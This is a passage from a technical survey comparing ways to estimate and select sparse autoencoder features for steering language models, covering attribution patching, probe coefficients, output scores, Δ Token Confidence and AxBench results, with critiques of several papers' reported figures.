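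The natural reply to the theorem is that nobody has to rely on the records. If a model's weights are open, $F$ is available, and anyone can compute its gradient at each prompt, which fixes the attribution for those prompts. People who can edit a model's activations usually have its weights too. The theorem therefore means that a claim about an effect needs a gradient, an intervention or a strong assumption behind it, but it gives no reason to think that effects are unknowable. Guo and colleagues accept this reading and still recommend association scores for finding candidates.

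### Three sources of error in a probe's prediction

A correlation does not give the expected change in the output under a given edit. To predict this change, Guo and colleagues use a linear probe on one feature at a time. Its input is the score $S = d_i^\top h$, where $h$ is the activation vector at the last position, and its coefficient is $\beta = \mathrm{Cov}(S, Y)/\mathrm{Var}(S)$. Multiplying $\beta$ by the edit's average effect on $S$ gives the probe-implied change $\rho(\Delta)$. For steering with strength 1, $\rho$ equals $\beta$.

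This prediction can differ from the attribution for three reasons. First, the probe fits one slope across all prompts, while an edit moves each prompt from its own starting point. If the response is curved, the fitted slope can differ from the average of the local slopes, and the Stein residual is that difference. Second, other coordinates are correlated with $S$ in natural text, so $\beta$ includes their influence even though the edit does not change them. This omitted-variable term also includes edits at token positions that the probe does not use. Third, an ablation is largest on the prompts where the feature is strongest. If the model is also more sensitive on those prompts, multiplying the average edit by the average gradient gives the wrong answer. The edit-gradient covariance corrects for this, and it is zero for steering because the edit is the same everywhere.

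As a formula, let $\gamma = \mathbb{E}[\nabla F(H)]$ be the mean gradient. Let $v$ be the movement of the whole of $H$ that accompanies the change in $S$ in natural text, that is, $\mathrm{Cov}(H, S)/\mathrm{Var}(S)$ times the average change in $S$. Then

$$\rho - \alpha = \underbrace{(\rho - v^\top\gamma)}_{\text{Stein residual}} + \underbrace{(v - \bar u)^\top \gamma}_{\text{omitted variable}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(\Delta(H) - \bar u)^\top(\nabla F(H) - \gamma)\right]}_{\text{edit-gradient covariance}} .$$

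The identity holds for any dataset because multiplying out the right-hand side gives the left. Computing the terms makes it informative by showing which of them is large.

In the example with $H = (X, X)$ and $F = x_2$, a probe on the first coordinate has $\beta = 1$. The edit is $\bar u = (1, 0)$, the accompanying movement is $v = (1, 1)$ and the gradient is $\gamma = (0, 1)$. The Stein residual is $1 - 1 = 0$, the omitted-variable term is $(0, 1)\cdot(0, 1) = 1$, and the covariance is zero because the edit is fixed. The probe predicts an increase of 1, but the true effect is 0. Feature splitting and absorption can produce similar cases in real dictionaries because these features' scores are correlated.

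Guo and colleagues give one such example for each term. The last column below follows directly from the functions:

| Activations | $F(x)$ | Edit | Probe-implied change | Attribution | Actual average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ or $1$, equally often | $x^3$ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| $(X, X)$ | $x_2$ | add 1 to the first coordinate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $0$ or $2$, equally often | $x^2/4$ | set to 0 | $-\tfrac12$ | $-1$ | $-\tfrac12$ |

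In the bottom row, the probe is exactly right and the attribution is twice as large as it should be. The attribution is itself an estimate, so a gap between it and a probe does not prove that the probe is wrong. Checking the probe requires carrying out the edit.

### Attribution patching

Attributions take little compute because one backward pass per prompt is enough for every feature in the dictionary. The pass returns the gradient $\nabla F(H)$ for the whole layer. The dot product of this gradient with a feature's decoder direction gives the slope $d_i^\top \nabla F(H)$, and multiplying the slope by the size of the edit gives the feature's attribution.

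The technique goes back to 2023 at the latest, and it grew out of activation patching. In activation patching, a researcher takes two prompts that differ in one detail, copies a single activation from one run into the other, and measures the change in the output. Every activation needs its own forward pass. According to *Attribution Patching*, this is acceptable for coarse components such as the residual stream at one position, but quickly becomes impractical for single neurons or for large models. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, therefore replaced the forward passes with a linear approximation. If $m$ is the output and $a$ the activation in question,

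$$m(a_{\text{patch}}) - m(a_{\text{clean}}) \approx \nabla_a m\big|_{a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the approximation to the connections between components. They used two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the importance of every connection, then pruned the least important ones. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, then found two classes of cases in which the approximation fails. In one, cancellation, positive and negative contributions offset each other in the estimate, so an important component appears not to matter.

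### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues brought attribution patching to SAE features. Their sparse feature circuits consist of the features with the largest estimated effects on a behaviour, together with the links between those features. To find one for subject-verb agreement, they proceeded as follows:

1. Take pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and define the output as the log-probability of "have" minus that of "has".
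2. Write the activations at many points in the model as SAE features plus a reconstruction error, and treat each feature and each error as a node in the computation.
3. Estimate, for every node, the effect of switching it to its value from the other prompt.
4. Average the estimates over the prompts and keep the nodes above a threshold. Then do the same for the links.

In a check on 30 inputs, the linear estimates were mostly good but too small in the first feed-forward layer and the early residual stream. Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients, which average the gradient over ten points between the two values. This was considerably more accurate but took correspondingly more compute.

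They judged a circuit $C$ by its faithfulness,

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} ,$$

where $m(C)$ is the output with everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit. About 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance in Pythia-70M and about 500 in Gemma 2 2B. With neurons in place of features, it took around 1,500 and 50,000 to account for half. The comparison is generous to the features, because a reconstruction error counts as one node although it is an entire vector. Marks and colleagues also left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation, since early features respond to specific words and the test prompts contained different ones.

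A second experiment used attributions to decide what to ablate. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female. They then used attribution patching to find 67 features in Pythia-70M behind the classifier's decisions. After looking at the texts that activate each feature, they judged 55 features irrelevant to the profession and zero-ablated them. On a balanced test set, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. The share of predictions that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Ablating the same number of random features barely changed either figure.

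In Gemma 2 2B, ablating 43 of 46 features raised accuracy from 67.7% to 76.0%, and retraining the final classification layer brought it to 95.0%. The procedure reverses the usual order of work by first shortlisting features according to their estimated effect. People look at the activating texts only afterwards, to decide which of the shortlisted features to remove.

### Tests on four models

Guo and colleagues compared attributions and probes on one SAE in each of four models. Their eleven tasks include recalling capitals and birthplaces, giving antonyms, subtracting two-digit numbers and working out who receives an object in a short story. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and 1,755 others to evaluate them. For most tests, they selected candidates using a significance test and FDFI, an association score that accounts for dependence between features. The table shows the number of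 candidates (counting a feature once for each task it was selected for), the median ratio of attribution to probe coefficient, and how often each method predicted the right sign for the effect of ablating one feature.

| Model | Layer | Dictionary size | Candidates | Attribution / coefficient | Sign right, gradient | Sign right, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 | 24,576 | 46 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
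| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 16,384 | 230 | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 | 131,072 | 457 | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 32,768 | 23 | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The median probe coefficient was between 20 and 40 times as large as the attribution. Noise in the coefficients does not explain this. If each coefficient equalled the attribution apart from sampling error, the median ratio of attribution to coefficient would be between 6.7% and 22.6%, depending on the model. The observed ratio was lower than in all 20,000 simulations for each model. The Stein residual and the omitted-variable term were both of the same order as the coefficient, so curvature and correlated coordinates each contribute.

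When choosing features, disagreements about sign matter more than the ratio. If every coefficient were exactly 30 times too large, ranking by coefficient and ranking by attribution would still give the same order. Among candidates whose coefficient and attribution both differed significantly from zero, the two had opposite signs in 27 of 141 cases (19%). The share was 22% to 36% over all candidates, but noise alone could account for that.

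The probe's sign agreement on ablations is 17% to 35%, worse than a coin toss, mostly because of the probe's design. The probe uses only the last position, whereas the ablation removes the feature at every position. If a feature is never active at the last position, the probe predicts no change, which Guo and colleagues count as a wrong sign. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, roughly a third of the candidates had a noticeable attribution but a probe-implied change of zero or close to it. Probes that used averages over all positions largely removed this problem, but they still overstated the attribution by a factor of about 3 to 18 and disagreed with its sign in 16% to 54% of cases. This sign disagreement is a fairer measure of how poorly association predicts direction, although it compares the probe with the attribution rather than with the realised effect.

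The gradient's advantage on single ablations is solid, and Guo and colleagues had chosen this test in advance. But the gradient predicts the size of an effect less reliably than its sign. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.60 and 0.57 in the two Gemma models.

Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. FDFI selected 39 features for this task. Ablating the highest-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403 with an edit a quarter of the size, so this feature had been suppressing the answer. The gradient closely predicted both changes.

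Guo and colleagues picked this case after seeing their aggregate results, so it shows what can happen but is not evidence of how often it does. They considered only tasks on which a feature set chosen by attribution had beaten one chosen by FDFI, and only one combination of model and task qualified. On the other two prompts they report from that combination, the 23rd feature raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.014 and 0.007.

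### Choosing features by attribution

To be useful for selection, attribution should find the features with the strongest effects. Guo and colleagues used 28 combinations of a model and a task, each with at least two FDFI-selected features. They steered with every feature in both directions and recorded which one changed the output most per unit of steering strength. The table shows how often each ranking put that feature first. Random choice would do so in about 3.3 of the 28 combinations.

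| Steering strength | FDFI | Probe coefficient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation of the score $S$ | 4 | 2 | 28 |
| 10 standard deviations | 3 | 2 | 17 |
| The feature's maximum activation | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Twice the maximum | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Five times the maximum | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The result in the top row is nearly guaranteed, because the attribution is the slope of the output and a small push measures that slope. The result of 16 of 28 at one maximum activation is more informative. The two association scores do no better than chance there. However, the analysis uses the same prompts for the attributions and the steering, which favours attribution, and the researchers designed it after seeing their main results.

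In a further test, Guo and colleagues used six rules to select sets of up to ten features for each task. They ablated each set on held-out prompts and compared the average change in the answer's log-probability, ignoring its sign. Differences are given in standard deviations of the log-probability within the task.

| Attribution compared with | Average advantage | Larger effect in (of 28) | Advantage on Gemma 2 2B |
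|---|---|---|---|
| Probe coefficient | 1.058 | 28 | 0.506 |
| Correlation | 0.949 | 28 | 0.370 |
| Rank test | 0.933 | 28 | 0.276 |
| Difference of class means | 0.724 | 24 | −0.005 |
| FDFI | 0.492 | 23 | −0.209 |

Attribution outperforms single-feature correlations and probe coefficients in every case. Whether it outperforms FDFI is uncertain, because FDFI's sets had the larger effects on Gemma 2 2B and the 95% interval for the overall difference, $[-0.179, 1.441]$, includes zero. The averages also depend heavily on Gemma 2 9B, where the advantage over correlation is about 2.0, compared with at most 0.4 in the other three models. Llama 3.1 8B contributes only 3 of the 28 combinations.

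The comparison also favors attribution by design. The attribution rule picks the set with the largest predicted ablation effect on the training prompts, and the test measures the ablation effect on held-out prompts. Association scores are not designed to predict this effect. A large effect may also be unwanted, since ablating features that the model needs for any sensible answer would score well too. The experiment did not include a comparison with random sets, which would have shown how large an effect such general damage produces. It does address the objection that association-based shortlists lose good features, at least for ablation, because the attribution rule considered every sufficiently active feature in the dictionary, not just those that had passed a screening.

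Adding up single-feature attributions can also mispredict the effect of ablating several features together. Guo and colleagues ablated ten features chosen by attribution on a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language. This should have raised the log-probability of "Italian" by 0.316 standard deviations, but it fell by 0.066. The one feature from the set that they also ablated alone behaved as predicted. Interactions between the features and the greater size of the joint edit can both contribute to such a discrepancy.

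### Strong edits

Attributions become less accurate as steering strength increases, which is consistent with the ranking counts. At one maximum activation, the actual slope differed from the attribution by more than half of the attribution's size for 4% to 24% of the FDFI-selected features, depending on the model, compared with 65% to 74% at five times the maximum. Users often need strengths in this higher range. Steering at one maximum activation changed the first token of the model's preferred answer in only 5% to 22% of cases, compared with 30% to 68% at five times the maximum.

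Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, explain where the error comes from. For an edit $\delta$ on one prompt, the next term in the expansion of the output is

$$\tfrac12\, \delta^\top \nabla^2 F(H)\, \delta ,$$

which measures how the slope itself changes along the edit. They found that this curvature arises mainly in the rest of the network and not at the component being edited. Across three model families it was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, with almost no correlation between the two ($r = 0.04$). A correction based on the local value gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

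They propose a reliability score, which is the absolute size of the curvature term divided by that of the first-order estimate. A score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. For steering, $\delta = s\,d_i$, so the estimate grows in proportion to $s$ and the curvature term in proportion to $s^2$. The score therefore grows in proportion to the steering strength, and a feature with a low score of 0.1 at a strength of one maximum activation has a score of 0.5 at five times that strength.

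Guo and colleagues averaged the steering response over pushes in the positive and negative directions, which cancels the curvature term. A user who pushes in only one direction will probably see larger deviations from the attribution than Guo and colleagues report, even at moderate strengths.

Adding the curvature term back to the estimate gives a second-order correction. Splitting the edit into several small steps and correcting each one improves the estimate further. With five steps, Zhang and Wang reduced the error in Llama 3.1 8B by up to 82%. Each component needs its own correction, which takes about three times as much compute as an ordinary backward pass. Intervening directly takes one forward pass per component and gives the exact effect, so it looks like the better choice for a short list of features. Plain attribution remains attractive for the earlier stage of screening a whole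 dictionary, because one pass covers all the candidates.

All of these estimates require the output to be a single number with a gradient. Guo and colleagues used the log-probability of a known correct answer and tested one layer per model. Someone who steers a model towards a topic or tone in free text has no correct answer whose log-probability they can differentiate, so they must first decide which tokens count as success.

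## Measuring a feature's effect on the next token

To test steering towards a topic, Arad and colleagues apply the logit lens to the feature's decoder direction and use the resulting 20 tokens as targets. They then amplify the feature on a neutral prompt and check whether the model's next-token distribution moves towards those tokens.

This test intervenes at a large steering strength, so it does not depend on a probe or a linear estimate. When Guo and colleagues gave a small push to the features with the largest probe coefficients, the coefficients were about 130 to 400 times as large as the measured effects. The coefficients and effects had opposite signs in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the model.

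### The input score and the output score

Arad and colleagues define two scores. The input score requires no intervention. For each feature they take between 20 and 100 sentences on which it is strongly active, and note the token with the highest activation in each. If $T$ is the set of these tokens and $\ell$ the feature's top 20 logit-lens tokens, the input score is the share of $T$ that also appears in $\ell$:

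$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}.$$

A high value means that the feature responds to the same words that its decoder direction points to.

The output score takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt "In my experience," and record the next-token distribution.
2. Run it again with the feature's activation raised by 10 times the largest activation of any feature on that prompt.
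3. In each run, find the token in $\ell$ that the model ranks highest. Call its rank $r$ and its probability $p$.
4. Weight the probability by the rank, and subtract the unsteered value from the steered one:

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}},$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. On a neutral prompt the unsteered value hardly matters, so Arad and colleagues can skip the first run and use one forward pass per feature. They report an average of six seconds per feature on one graphics card, which comes to about 27 hours for a dictionary of 16,384 features.

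The rank weight makes almost no difference. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and a token with a probability of 1% can rank no lower than 100th, so its weight is at least 0.9996. In practice, the output score is the probability of the most likely token on the list. This lowers the scores of features for concepts with many spellings. A feature that gives each of its 20 tokens a probability of 5% scores 0.05, even though those tokens account for all of the probability. A feature that gives one token a probability of 50% scores 0.5.

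### The "primary" and "hair" features

Arad and colleagues illustrate the two scores with a pair of features from Gemma 2, which they steer after the words "She saw a":

| | "primary" feature | "hair" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 8 | 22 |
| Input score | 0.822 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.808 |
| Text at a moderate strength | "a teacher who was responsible for teaching her son" | "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess" |
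| Text at a high strength | repeats "school" | repeats "hair" |

The paper describes the "primary" feature as having no steering effect at a moderate strength, where the model mentioned a teacher. But the feature probably caused that mention, because the model wrote about a woman dressed in black at a low strength and repeated "school" over and over at a high strength. The paper explains the high-strength text by suggesting that the model continues as if the previous word had been "primary". Later layers seem to treat this layer-8 feature as information about the current word and predict what usually follows it.

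A near-zero output score therefore means that a feature does not promote the tokens on its own list. It may still promote other tokens, and this feature might have worked for someone who wanted text about schools.

Steering with some features that score high on both measures produces a word that often accompanies their top token. One feature at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B has "contact" at the top of its list but produces "lenses", which is further down. Another has "entered" at the top and produces "into". Arad and colleagues checked this pattern with pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. They found that features with an input score of at least 0.1 tended to generate words that often accompany their top token, whatever their output score. They suggest that such features may be less suitable for steering even when the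 output score is high.

### Differences between layers and the effect of filtering

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer, for a total of 2,600 in Gemma 2 2B and 4,200 in Gemma 2 9B. In the first half of both networks, input scores were mostly high and output scores were close to zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both.

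To test whether the output score predicts how well a feature steers, they generated texts of up to 20 tokens from 50 neutral openings at 12 steering strengths. They measured success by the average number of tokens per text that were among the feature's top 20 tokens. They discarded strengths at which this average exceeded 3, then chose the remaining strength with the highest ratio of success to perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability.

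Without a filter, average success was about 0.5 to 0.6 tokens per text. Requiring an output score of at least 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised average success by about 0.4. With a minimum score of 0.9, average success reached 1.1 to 1.4. Removing the same number of features at random did not significantly improve success.

Part of this gain comes from the choice of layer. When Arad and colleagues used only later layers (from 16 in the 2B model and 24 in the 9B model), success was about 0.8 without a filter. Layer choice accounts for roughly a third of the total improvement and the output score for the rest, so the score does more than indirectly select late layers.

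The test is partly circular because it measures success by counting the same 20 tokens that define the output score. A feature that makes "hair" likely after one prompt will naturally produce "hair" in longer texts. The result is still somewhat informative, since the score uses a single prompt and a strength of 10, while the texts use 50 prompts and strengths chosen partly for fluency. It shows that a one-token test predicts how often certain words appear in short texts. Testing whether those texts are about the concept a user had in mind requires a different judge.

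### Output scores on AxBench

AxBench provides a language-model judge that rates concept, relevance and fluency. Arad and colleagues applied the output score to AxBench's concepts for two layers of Gemma 2 9B and report a two- to threefold improvement in SAE steering. The table shows their runs alongside the scores Wu and colleagues had already published. Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, which learns a single steering direction from labelled examples. LoReFT is a less restricted form of the same kind of training.

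| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, published by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
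| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The large improvement is relative to the published SAE scores. Compared with the same study's unfiltered runs, the strictest filter raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (86%) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (21%). At layer 31, three quarters of the apparent gain over the published score was already present without filtering.

Arad and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered runs scored higher because they sampled different instructions or because the judge is unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o mini. The order of averaging may be another reason. Wu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each text and then average over texts. Arad and colleagues first average each rating over a concept's five test instructions and then take the harmonic mean.

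Suppose one text has ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and another has 0, 2 and 2. The original procedure, which averages last, gives both texts a score of zero. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2, and a score of 1.2. Averaging first never produces a lower score than averaging last, so it favours the new SAE runs over all the published baselines. The comparison between filtered and unfiltered runs does not have this problem, because both use the same procedure.

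Arad and colleagues also state that, at layer 20, filtered SAEs reach 90.7% of the performance of the best method that edits internal representations. That percentage matches a comparison with LoRA's score ($0.546 / 0.602 = 0.907$), but the best score in this group is ReFT-r1's 0.630, which makes the correct figure 86.7%. The group also leaves out LoReFT, which edits representations too, and the filtered SAEs reach only 70% of LoReFT's score.

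A more basic problem is that AxBench pairs each concept with one fixed feature, so when the filter rejects a feature, its concept drops out of the average. The baselines are still scored on all 500 concepts. The filtered score of 0.546 therefore covers only the concepts whose features passed, and someone who needs one of the other concepts still has no feature for it.

Later evidence on the filter is less favourable. *From Input to Output* (2026) introduces DAFI, an agent that explains which inputs activate a feature and which outputs the feature affects. A language model then uses these explanations to judge whether the feature is worth steering with. On 500 AxBench pairs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the researchers varied the share of pairs that each filter kept and measured the area under the resulting curve of steering scores. DAFI's area was 30.5% larger than the output score's and 23.2%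 larger than the area with no filter. If both percentages use the same measure, the output score did about 6% worse than no filter. Developers of a rival method ran the test, and the area gives weight to lenient thresholds, where the output score helps little. Still, the test used steered texts from AxBench's own protocol, so it is a reason to check the filter on a new model or layer before relying on it.

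### Δ Token Confidence

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, propose a criterion that needs no list of target tokens. It measures how much steering changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. For a distribution with largest probabilities $p_{(1)} \ge \dots \ge p_{(k)}$, they define

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_{(j)}, \qquad \Delta C_k = C_k^{\text{steered}} - C_k^{\text{unsteered}} .$$

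A lower $C_k$ means higher confidence. The method computes the change in $C_k$ after the prompt "From my experience," at a steering strength of 10, and favors features that produce a large change in either direction.

In the experiments they set $k = 1$, so the score reduces to

$$\Delta C_1 = \log \frac{p_{(1)}^{\text{unsteered}}}{p_{(1)}^{\text{steered}}} .$$

If the top token's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the result is $\log 0.25 \approx -1.39$, whichever token is now at the top. A feature that raises the top probability this much by promoting a comma scores the same as one that does so by promoting "hair". A feature that replaces the top token with another of equal probability scores zero, even though it has changed the prediction. The criterion can therefore detect the kind of effect the "primary" feature has, which the output score misses, but it does not show what the effect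 is.

Wang and colleagues compared the two criteria on 90 SAEs that they had trained themselves, 30 for each of three models. For each SAE they chose 100 features with descriptions written by a language model, and scored the steering with AxBench's method:

| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
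| Δ Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |
| Advantage of Δ Token Confidence over output score | 41% | 37% | 13% |

The bottom row is calculated from the two above it and averages 30%, but Wang and colleagues claim an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score. Their figure seems to be a difference in percentage points. On average, Δ Token Confidence raised the unselected scores by 128% and the output score raised them by 75%, a difference of about 53 points.

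Even the 30% is probably too high. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues steered with several sets of features, such as the one to five with the most extreme changes in each direction, and kept the best set. Choosing the best of several small sets after seeing the results would improve the average even if the ranking were random. For the output score, they used only sets of the size that had worked best for the competing method. Choosing the set on half of the instructions and scoring it on the other half would remove this advantage.

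The edit is also unclear. The paper describes it as multiplying the feature's activation by 10. This would have no effect on a feature that is inactive on the prompt, as most features are. If the code follows this description, only features that are already active on "From my experience," can meet the criterion.

### Interpretability and steering across 90 autoencoders

Wang and colleagues asked more broadly whether SAEs with more interpretable features also steer better. They scored interpretability by how well a description of a feature predicts its activation. A language model reads 15 excerpts on which the feature is active, writes a short description, and uses it to guess which of 14 further excerpts activate the feature. Ten of the 14 are random excerpts on which the feature is mostly inactive, so guessing "none" every time would be right about 71% of the time.

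Kendall's $\tau_b$ between the two rankings of SAEs was 0.298, with a 95% interval of 0.159 to 0.419. Apart from ties, $\tau_b$ is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders, so the more interpretable SAE was also the better one for steering in about 65% of pairs.

The agreement was strongest in the sparsest dictionaries. $\tau_b$ was 0.54 with about 50 active features per token, 0.18 with 160, and −0.22 with 520. Each value comes from just 15 SAEs, and only the first is clearly different from zero. Jørgensen and Hansen later found little difference in steering between sparser and denser dictionaries from Gemma Scope.

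These comparisons all use averages over whole dictionaries, so they do not show whether the features with the best descriptions within one dictionary are also the best ones to steer with, which a user choosing a feature would like to know.

After selection by Δ Token Confidence, the correlation between interpretability and the gain from selection was −0.069, with an interval that includes zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is irrelevant or even harmful for the most effective features. However, the gain is the percentage by which each SAE improves on its own unselected score. If interpretable SAEs start with higher scores and improve by the same percentage as the others, they also end with higher scores. Interpretability could therefore be uncorrelated with the gain but positively correlated with the final score. The paper does not report the correlation with the final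 score.

### Representation and intervention scores for linguistic features

*Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares detection and steering for single features. It covers 18 linguistic phenomena in Llama 3.1 8B, including past tense, simile and politeness. For each phenomenon, it uses sentences that contain it and two kinds of controls. Minimal pairs change only the relevant element, even if this breaks the grammar, as in "The book on the shelf are all about history". Counterfactual sentences lack the phenomenon but remain grammatical.

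The representation score combines two probabilities, one for whether the phenomenon is sufficient to activate the feature and one for whether it is necessary. The intervention score combines the effects of raising the feature's activation to 10 and of ablating it. In both cases GPT-4o judges whether the phenomenon has become more or less prominent in the generated text, and random features from the same layer serve as a control. If $P$ is the success rate for the chosen feature and $P_0$ the rate for random ones, then

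$$E_{\text{raise}} = \frac{P - P_0}{1 - P_0}, \qquad E_{\text{ablate}} = \frac{P - P_0}{P},$$

with separate rates for the two edits, and the intervention score is the harmonic mean of these effects. The next table shows four of the five features that they tested. The fifth phenomenon, causality, has a different feature in each of the two tests, so its scores do not form a pair.

| Phenomenon | Layer | Representation score | Raising succeeds (feature / random) | Ablation succeeds (feature / random) | Intervention score |
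|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 8 | 100 | 12% / 4% | 48% / 44% | 8.3 |
| Linking verb | 18 | 92.4 | 52% / 24% | 48% / 40% | 22.9 |
| Simile | 26 | 92.2 | 72% / 52% | 48% / 52% | 6.9 |
| Politeness | 31 | 98.1 | 60% / 32% | 44% / 20% | 46.9 |

All four features detect their phenomenon almost perfectly, but their intervention scores range from 6.9 to 46.9. The simile feature's low combined score is misleading for someone who wants to steer a model towards more similes. Raising the feature has a normalised effect of $(0.72 - 0.52)/(1 - 0.52) = 0.42$, about the same as the 0.41 for raising the politeness feature. The simile feature scores much lower than the politeness feature only because ablating it did not work, which may mean that other features also produce similes.

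This leaves the past-tense feature as the clearest example of good detection and weak control. The evidence is thin, since Jing and colleagues ran 50 trials per feature and 12% is 6 successes. They also raised every feature to the same activation of 10, which may be too low for some. Because they sampled continuations and rated whole texts, their scores are noisier than measurements of next-token probabilities, but closer to what a user would notice.

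### The dispute over simple baselines

Wu and colleagues concluded from AxBench that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. Arad and colleagues replied that the features had been poorly chosen. In May 2026 Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal, claiming in its title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Their method again uses activations, but with human labels instead of machine-written descriptions.

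They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag their own questions. The selection works as follows:

1. For every post, compute the share of tokens on which each feature is active, and predict a tag whenever this share exceeds a threshold.
2. Score the match between each feature and each tag with a version of the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Their version gives false positives extra weight. For a tag on 1% of posts, one false positive counts about as much as ten missed posts.
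3. Drop tags with fewer than 50 posts.
4. Drop features with an output score below 0.001.
5. Keep the 50 best pairs of a feature and a tag.

They then chose a steering strength for each pair, using 20 instructions and cross-validation, so that the score came from different texts than the ones used to choose the strength.

They tested layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B and report the scores only in plots. For several forums, SAE steering was about level with Wu and colleagues' LoRA result of around 0.6. This is far above the published SAE scores and above the difference of class means, a simple baseline that scored 0.322 and 0.158 on this model. Prompting still scored higher, but the gap nearly closed on the concept rating alone, so most of the remaining difference lies in fluency and following the instruction.

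Removing step 4, the only step that involves an intervention, made little difference. This seems to contradict Arad and colleagues, who argue that activations do little to predict which features steer well. However, Jørgensen and Hansen had tuned other parts of the selection by checking how well the chosen features steered at layer 32, so their method still draws on interventions without step 4. The method also worked on layer 17 and on four of the forums, which were not used in the tuning.

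The most puzzling comparison is with an earlier variant from Wu and colleagues. For each concept, they searched for the feature whose activations best separated labelled examples with the concept from those without it. This method also used association and labelled text, but it scored only 0.186 and 0.143, no better than choosing by description. One likely reason for the difference is that Wu and colleagues fixed the concepts in advance, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the tags that some feature matched especially well, in effect choosing the concepts along with the features. Jørgensen and Hansen also used sparser dictionaries and simpler labels, often a single word.

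The comparison with LoRA is uneven because nobody retrained LoRA on the new labels. Prompting also improved with these labels, which suggests that they were easier to steer towards. Jørgensen and Hansen also could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same method. Their results do show that SAE steering in Gemma 2 9B can exceed the low AxBench average. When the user cannot choose the concept, prompting is still the better choice on this benchmark.

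They also found that the AxBench judge made errors. A feature they had labelled "ornithology" led the model to describe Walt Disney as a mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches, but the judge rated the concept as absent. Such errors lower the measured scores of features that work. In a small trial, Danish students tended to be more generous than the automatic judge on some ratings, but the trial did not show a clear bias towards any steering method.

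### What a one-token test misses

The output score and Δ Token Confidence both examine a single position after a single prompt. A small shift there can add up over a longer text. Suppose that steering gives the model a 0.5% chance of mentioning a topic at each token. A next-token test at the same strength would record a value of about 0.005, below the threshold of 0.01. But in a text of 128 tokens the chance of at least one mention would be

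$$1 - 0.995^{128} \approx 47\% ,$$

if the tokens were independent. In practice an early mention makes further ones more likely. The output score's high steering strength makes weak effects easier to see, but it also takes the model far from the conditions under which people normally steer.

Some effects appear late in a text. Jørgensen and Hansen steered with an "alcohol" feature and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. It answered correctly, then added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave this text the highest score for the concept, although a test of only its first few tokens would have shown an ordinary answer.

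Other effects appear only in a suitable context. The neutral prompt "In my experience," contains no request to refuse and no calculation to check, so a feature that promotes refusals or careful reasoning may show no effect. A user can switch to a prompt where the behaviour could occur, but must then choose a token to represent it, and that choice can be misleading when the behaviour is abstract.

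Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, give the example of backtracking, in which a reasoning model stops to reconsider a step. A feature that reliably triggers backtracking might represent uncertainty, or it might only make the token "Wait" more likely. Either kind of feature would do well in a next-token test that looks for "Wait" and could pass a steering test. If the feature only promotes the word, the model would presumably also write "Wait" where there is no error to find.

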